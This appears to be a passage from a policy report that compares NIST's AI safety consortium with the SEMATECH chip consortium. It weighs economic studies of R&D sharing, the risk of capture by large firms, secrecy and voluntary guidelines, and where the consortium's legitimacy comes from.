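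Irwin and Klenow used financial data on 71 US firms from 1970 to 1993, a total of 689 yearly observations, but the sample included only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared members with nonmembers, adjusting for each firm's usual level of R&D, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a drop of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the ratio of R&D to sales. Applying a typical estimate of 1.4 points to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion gave a reduction of about $300 million a year. They interpreted this as support for the hypothesis that members shared research and so duplicated less of it.

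In their model, a small benefit can produce a saving of this size. Suppose the 14 members are equally large, each pays 1 percent of its sales, the government matches the total, and everyone can use all the results. Each company then has access to research worth 28 percent of its sales. If a dollar of that research replaces θ dollars of the company's own, its total R&D spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales. A fall of 1.4 points requires a θ of about 0.09, so each consortium dollar only had to replace about nine cents of a member's own research. Such a small saving was enough because the member got access to 28 dollars of research for every dollar it paid. A shared AI test could likewise be worth building even if it saved each developer very little.

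Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH members' profits rose relative to other firms', but the size of the gain depended on how they measured it. They found no clear effect on investment or productivity. They also warned against crediting SEMATECH with the industry's recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with some of the original data and code and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of regressions had swapped labels, and one coefficient published as −1.04 percentage points should have been about −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang then sorted the firms by type, added 46 more and extended the data to 1998.

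In the larger sample, the estimated effect of SEMATECH membership ranged from a rise in R&D of about 1 percentage point of sales to a fall of more than 6, depending on which firms were included and how they were weighted. A method that corrects a known bias in Irwin and Klenow's approach could not distinguish SEMATECH's effect from zero. The paper cautiously concluded that members' R&D probably fell somewhat.

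They disagreed even more about what a fall in R&D spending would mean. Suppose two companies each need the same $90 million of preliminary research before spending $30 million on a product that would earn $110 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $75 million and makes a profit, and total R&D rises from nothing to $150 million. Sharing can therefore raise spending, and a commitment to joint research may lower it if each company's research does little to help the other. Whether spending rises or falls does not show which hypothesis is right or whether the subsidy was justified.

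The findings also differ because other researchers asked different questions. Link, Teece and Finan estimated what members earned on a sample of completed projects, while Horrigan looked at stock prices after SEMATECH's technical announcements.

| Study | What it measured | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | Members' R&D spending compared with other firms' | 71 firms, 1970–1993 | A fall of 1.0 to 1.8 points of sales |
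| Flamm and Wang | The same, with corrections | 46 more firms, data to 1998 | Probably some fall, with large uncertainty |
| Link, Teece and Finan | Members' private return on projects | Sample of projects completed by April 1993 | Some work would not have paid outside a collaboration |
| Horrigan | Stock prices after announcements | Members and other firms | Gains for companies that both made and used chips, little for pure chip makers |

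None of these studies measured the benefit to society as a whole, which Irwin and Klenow considered essential for deciding whether to fund similar bodies. For Flamm and Wang, the only certain evidence of SEMATECH's value was that its members kept it going after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Three companies had left by then, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing chip-making processes toward funding equipment suppliers, but those that stayed evidently thought it worth the cost.

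This test works less well for an AI safety consortium. A chip company could see whether a new machine made better chips, and it kept any profit that resulted. Many of the people who would benefit from safer AI are outside the companies that build it. If AI developers kept paying for NIST's consortium, they might be doing so for its research or to be able to say that they belong.

SEMATECH offers a clearer lesson about contributions. In the theory Flamm and Wang summarize, a joint venture produces the most useful research when members decide together how much to spend, and the least when each decides alone and can use the others' work without contributing. Suppose a safety test would cost $100,000 to build and be worth $10,000 to each of 50 members. No member would build it alone, even though it would be worth $500,000 to the group. Charging each member $2,000 would pay for it. SEMATECH had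 such a charge, but NIST requires only a $1,000 fee and "reasonable efforts", so it relies heavily on members' goodwill.

Research on Japanese consortia gives another reason for modest expectations. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found that these consortia did better when members' research was useful to one another and worse when members competed directly for customers, as the leading AI developers do.

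### Capture by large companies

Under the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, regulatory capture is the process by which special interests affect what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it, and the companies have their own interests. This fits NIST, which needs advice on testing advanced models from the few firms that build them.

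Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how companies influence AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues officials consider, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, or rules that favor some goals over others. These interviews reflect expert opinion and cannot establish how often companies succeeded.

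*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies then made. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted, and the effect grew as businesses made up more of the commenters. Anyone could comment on those rules, so an open process does not guarantee equal influence. The findings may not apply fully to NIST, whose voluntary guidelines give companies less reason to fight over the wording.

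Membership counts are also a poor guide to who does the work. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the people each organization assigned to groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. In the members-only groups, 20 of 397 organizations (5 percent) supplied half of all representatives. Each organization has one vote, but one with many representatives can argue its position more often and coordinate across groups.

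If participation in NIST's consortium were as concentrated as in the W3C, about nine of its 187 institutions would supply half the participants. It could be less concentrated, because NIST's fee is low and the W3C's may favor large organizations. NIST could settle the question by publishing how many people each member has named and which groups they belong to.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) responds to concerns about capture by arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups, such as lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry, would also try to sway an AI regulator. This is a reasonable reply for a licensing agency, but it does not address the concern that Wei's experts stressed. A large developer could benefit without shutting out rivals, by persuading NIST to leave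 a difficult test out of a guideline.

NIST's final say over group decisions and its low fee are better safeguards. SEMATECH's minimum payment kept out smaller chip makers, and most of the ten nonmembers whose executives GAO interviewed had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the dues. NIST removed that barrier, but members still need staff time to have much influence.

### Bland texts, secrecy and voluntary effort

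Critics would also be partly right to expect a group of banks, advocates and AI developers to agree only on bland texts. But even an agreement on how to report tests, without a pass mark, would help buyers compare results.

Consortium members can also reach strong agreement too early. Issues in Science and Technology warns that an industry with a single vision of a young technology may overlook better approaches. In AI, if most members adopted written question sets as the main test of chemical risk, laboratories might spend less on testing what beginners can do with a model's help. A consortium at this stage might do more good by running several methods side by side than by choosing one.

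Critics sometimes underrate the case for keeping consortium discussions private. GAO reported that SEMATECH's members learned by talking to one another that many of them were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. They would have been less candid in public. AI developers may likewise be hiding the same failed safeguards from one another.

But SEMATECH also faced outside scrutiny. Congressional leaders asked GAO to review it every year, and from 1990 SEMATECH kept a detailed list of what each project would deliver and when. Auditors found that it had overstated its early goals. It had promised to restore US leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992 but was on course only to match Japan's equipment. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced a panel on SEMATECH in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, later said that it had met its technology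 goals. Outsiders can weigh these claims because SEMATECH stated a goal and a date. NIST's consortium does not seem to have had a comparable public review, and its task groups have no published deadlines.

The objection that members have no duty to act also applied to much of SEMATECH's work. In 1990 its members approved voluntary guidelines for working more closely with suppliers, and executives at 23 of the 26 supplier companies that GAO interviewed said relations had improved. Voluntary guidance can evidently change behavior when following it helps the company. AI developers likewise have an incentive to adopt tests that make their products more reliable for customers. They have much less incentive to adopt tests that might delay a release because of a danger to people who aren't customers, so critics are right to want those tests required by law or contract.

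### Where legitimacy comes from

Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made, including how open the process is and whether anyone can hold decision makers accountable. An institution can do well on one and badly on another.

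NIST's consortium did best on participation, at least at first. Its launch list included AI developers, universities, a labor organization and civil rights groups, a much wider range than the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026. But individuals cannot join, and half of the nonprofits on the launch list are no longer listed. Tenants and patients can take part only through a member organization that represents them and can spare someone to attend.

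The consortium does much worse on procedure. Members do not elect the leadership, and NIST can overrule a group and publishes no minutes or reasons. After NIST dropped AI fairness from the skills it expected of members, Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, argued that the agency had misunderstood the research. Smith and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. With varieties other than standard American and British English, its comprehension was 9 percent worse and demeaning content was 25 percent worse. Fairness can therefore be measured, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain NIST's decision. NIST may have had other reasons, but members had no formal way to ask for them or to vote on the change.

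Results are the hardest to judge. Task Group 8's feedback on the practices for containing AI agents is the clearest link so far between a consortium group and a finished text, but outsiders cannot tell how much the feedback mattered. By contrast, government buyers can use NIST's face recognition tests to compare products, even though developers have no vote on their scores. If the consortium helped to produce something as useful, its weak procedures would matter less to most people, though perhaps not to the groups whose concerns it had left out.

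### Whether legitimacy is useful in itself

Legitimacy has practical uses. Poster and colleagues argue that a partnership gains legitimacy when its whole membership has a voice, and that this can help it win funding. Legitimacy could also make standards easier to adopt. For example, if NIST proposed that hospitals test chatbots with real patients before buying them, a hospital whose engineer helped write the proposal would be more likely to accept it, and the engineer could explain the reasons to skeptical colleagues. Companies that have argued over a draft for a year may also raise fewer objections when it reaches a standards committee.

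This argument seems right, so a consortium could be worthwhile even if NIST's staff wrote every word of its guidelines. But the argument works only if outsiders can learn something from members' support. Suppose a city official thinks a new NIST test has a 50 percent chance of being good, and expects a member to endorse a good test 90 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. If the member endorses it, she should raise her estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. If members have to use the same approved statement whatever they think, the statement is equally likely whether the test is good or bad, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

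NIST's 2026 publicity rule makes the consortium's legitimacy less useful, because officials can still cite the number of members but a member that thinks a draft is poor cannot tell the public. People might also mistake membership for agreement. NIST could announce that a guideline reflects the work of 187 institutions even if most had never read it, and a legislator might take that as a reason not to hold hearings.

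NIST could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a short note with each draft. The note would name the members who worked on the draft and summarize any objections they want on the record, leaving out anything confidential. A standards committee could then distinguish the points the members had settled from those they had merely stopped discussing.
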